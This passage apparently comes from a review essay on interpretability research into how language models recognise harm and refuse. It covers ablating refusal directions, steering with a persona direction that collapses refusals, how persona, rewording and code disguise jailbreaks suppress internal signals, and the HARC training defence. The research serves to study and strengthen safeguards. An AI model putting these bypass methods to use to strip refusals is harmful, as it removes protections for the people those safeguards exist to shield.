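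The results differed for Llama-3.1 8B, where moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone accounted for 59%. The researcher took these measurements at an earlier layer than those in the table. At that layer, OLMo-3's figures were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgement. The models therefore still differ, but OLMo-3's gap between refusal and judgement is much smaller than in the table.

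Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, with 54% for refusal from 16 moral directions and 38% from the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to settle how it compares with judgement. The only evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is that its refusal direction resembles its harm direction more than it resembles the other moral directions. That resemblance doesn't show that the harm signal causes refusal.

The Llama result may explain why ablation damaged that model's moral judgement. If refusal and moral judgement use much of the same information, a direction estimated from refusals may carry some of it. Two common measures of separation did not detect this. Llama's directions for refusing and for judging had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, and after ablation a classifier could still identify moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy, even though the model used that information less well.

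Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply-inversion test. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. In a more careful version, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". This study's evidence that a harm direction controls a model's stated judgement therefore comes only from Qwen.

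### Persona and the expression of refusal

A model might also recognise harm and form a refusal signal, but still not refuse because of something later in its processing. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a persona direction by contrasting prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it the opposite, then added this direction to the activations while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

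| Intervention | Llama-3.1 8B: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add the persona direction | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add it, then remove it at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Add it, then remove it two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add it, then remove a random direction two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Add it, with the refusal direction added earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |
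| Add it, with the refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The last two rows are the best evidence for this. Strengthening the refusal signal after the persona direction arrived at least partly restored refusals, while strengthening it before then did not.

Their most striking result, the recovery to 96.8%, is less informative because removing a direction at the layer where they just added it mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and the comparison with a random direction shows that the recovery was specific to that direction.

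Zhong and Li also argue that the persona direction can't simply be cancelling the refusal direction, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama. But adding 30 units of the persona direction would lower the component along the refusal direction by 5.4, which could matter if the refusal signal is small. Cancellation may therefore explain part of the effect.

With the persona direction added, 56.2% of Llama's responses were degenerate and 42.2% bypassed refusal, so most of its lost refusals did not become answers. Because every condition except the baseline added the persona direction, the experiment shows that a persona can suppress refusal, but not how much refusal depends on persona in an unmodified model. If refusal does depend on persona, then part of what produces it is a general trait that affects many other responses.

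### What pretraining contributes

A model could learn to recognise harm from ordinary text, with safety training adding only the link to refusal. Maruyama and Pace tested this by taking harm directions from earlier stages of Olmo 3's training and adding them to the finished chat model. Directions from the earliest stages produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Directions from late pretraining, before the model had been trained as an assistant, modestly increased refusals, and directions from any stage of post-training increased them much more.

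A direction that forms during pretraining can therefore influence refusal in the later chat model. This is consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's results for the same model. Moral directions formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, whereas the refusal direction was mostly new. The simplest explanation is that pretraining supplies much of the recognition of harm and post-training makes refusal sensitive to it. However, the harm directions changed most at the start of post-training, so that stage seems to have altered recognition as well.

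Steering the chat model by adding a harm direction sometimes made it refuse nearly everything, but subtracting the direction lowered the refusal rate only modestly from its baseline of about 31%. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal. That would also explain why the harm direction accounted for only a third of the refusal effect in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment.

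### Training models to link harm and refusal

If post-training creates the link between harm and refusal, different training might create a stronger one. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC*. They first measured how similar the harm and refusal directions were in existing models. In Llama-3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between the two was between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

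In Llama, jailbreaks differed in how they affected the harm and refusal signals. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Rewriting a request to look innocent suppressed only the harm signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The harm signal often returned once the model began to write a harmful answer, but by then it was too late to stop the answer.

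*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ablated a harm direction at a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The models then refused substantially fewer jailbreaks, and their output stayed coherent. We would expect this if recognising harm feeds into refusing. But in the middle layers of Llama, a harm direction may overlap with the refusal direction, so ablating it could also have removed some of the refusal signal directly.

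Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models to express both signals on harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, their method minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how strongly the activations point along the harm and refusal directions, and m is the strength that each should reach. The loss is zero once both are strong enough. A similar loss applies while the model writes its response, and further terms train it to refuse harmful requests and to keep its normal responses to harmless ones.

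The next table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, and general ability over five benchmarks.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
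| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning a model with HARC made its harm and refusal directions more similar in the targeted layers and in later ones, so the gap between them depends at least partly on training. Comparisons between model families are less useful for judging the effect of training because families differ in so many ways. Chua and colleagues describe the gap at the prompt as clearest in Llama and Gemma and less clear in Mistral and Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the low similarities they report for Qwen.

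"Coupling" may be too strong a word for what the training did. The loss rewards a model for expressing two signals at the same time, which it could learn to do without making one cause the other. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves normal responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pairing the signals. But HARC worked poorly against requests disguised as code. In Llama, it reduced that attack's success rate only from 35% to 29%. These requests produced almost no harm signal for training to strengthen, which suggests that HARC relies on the model's existing recognition of harm.

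Ablating the refusal direction before and after HARC would be a useful test. By the earlier formula, ablation directly removes 1% of a pure harm signal when the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is 0.1, but would remove 49% if it were 0.7. Training could therefore make it harder to remove refusal without also damaging the recognition of harm. If so, developers would partly determine how separable the two are.

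### Why a dissociation does not establish separate functions

It is tempting to argue that if ablation removes refusal and spares other abilities, refusal must be a separate function. But a shared process with a removable output would give the same result. Suppose that one process, f, computes how harmful a request is, and the model uses the answer for two purposes:

h = f(request)

refusal signal = h, answer to "is this harmful?" = h

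Ablating the refusal direction sets the refusal signal to zero, so the model stops refusing. Its judgment of harm doesn't change, although both abilities depend on exactly the same computation. Similarly, unplugging a printer stops a computer from printing a document but not from displaying it, even though the same word processor produces both the printed page and the one on the screen.

The same limit applies to the reply-inversion test. Evidence that a model can judge harm without refusing does not establish that refusal has its own way of detecting harm.

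A double dissociation would be stronger evidence, and Reblitz-Richardson looked for something like one in OLMo-3 by removing a direction for moral judgement at a single layer. Accuracy on moral judgement hardly changed, from 74.2% to 75.8%, but the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%. Removing random directions left the refusal rate at 62%. Apparently, a model doesn't always need a direction that predicts its moral judgements in order to make them. Removing the refusal direction at that same layer didn't stop refusals either. Out of 100 requests, the model refused 33 it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused.

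Even a successful double dissociation would not prove that safety is separable in a model's weights. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the assumption that selective impairments reveal separate modules. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, Plaut trained a network to get from written words to their meanings, and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones. As a result, the network relied more on its recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, for concrete words, and more on its feed-forward connections for abstract words. Damaging the feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for one kind.

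The double dissociation correctly revealed a difference between two distinct sets of connections in the network. But the difference was in how the network processed words, and someone who inferred an "abstract word module" would have been wrong. A refusal direction and a harm direction could likewise be real and distinct without each belonging to its own function.

Chance is another explanation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that these were the extremes of normal variation in performance. The large drop in refusals after ablation is too consistent across models to be due to chance. Small differences in moral judgement on a few dozen scenarios could more easily be due to chance, especially when researchers try many directions and keep the most selective one.

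The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that dissociations can't reliably reveal the structure of a mind as a matter of abstract principle, though he doesn't conclude that they are useless. Researchers have to weigh each one alongside other evidence. For refusal, the most useful additional evidence would come from tracing how a model computes its harm signal, then disrupting that computation to see whether moderation, moral judgement and ordinary comprehension also get worse.
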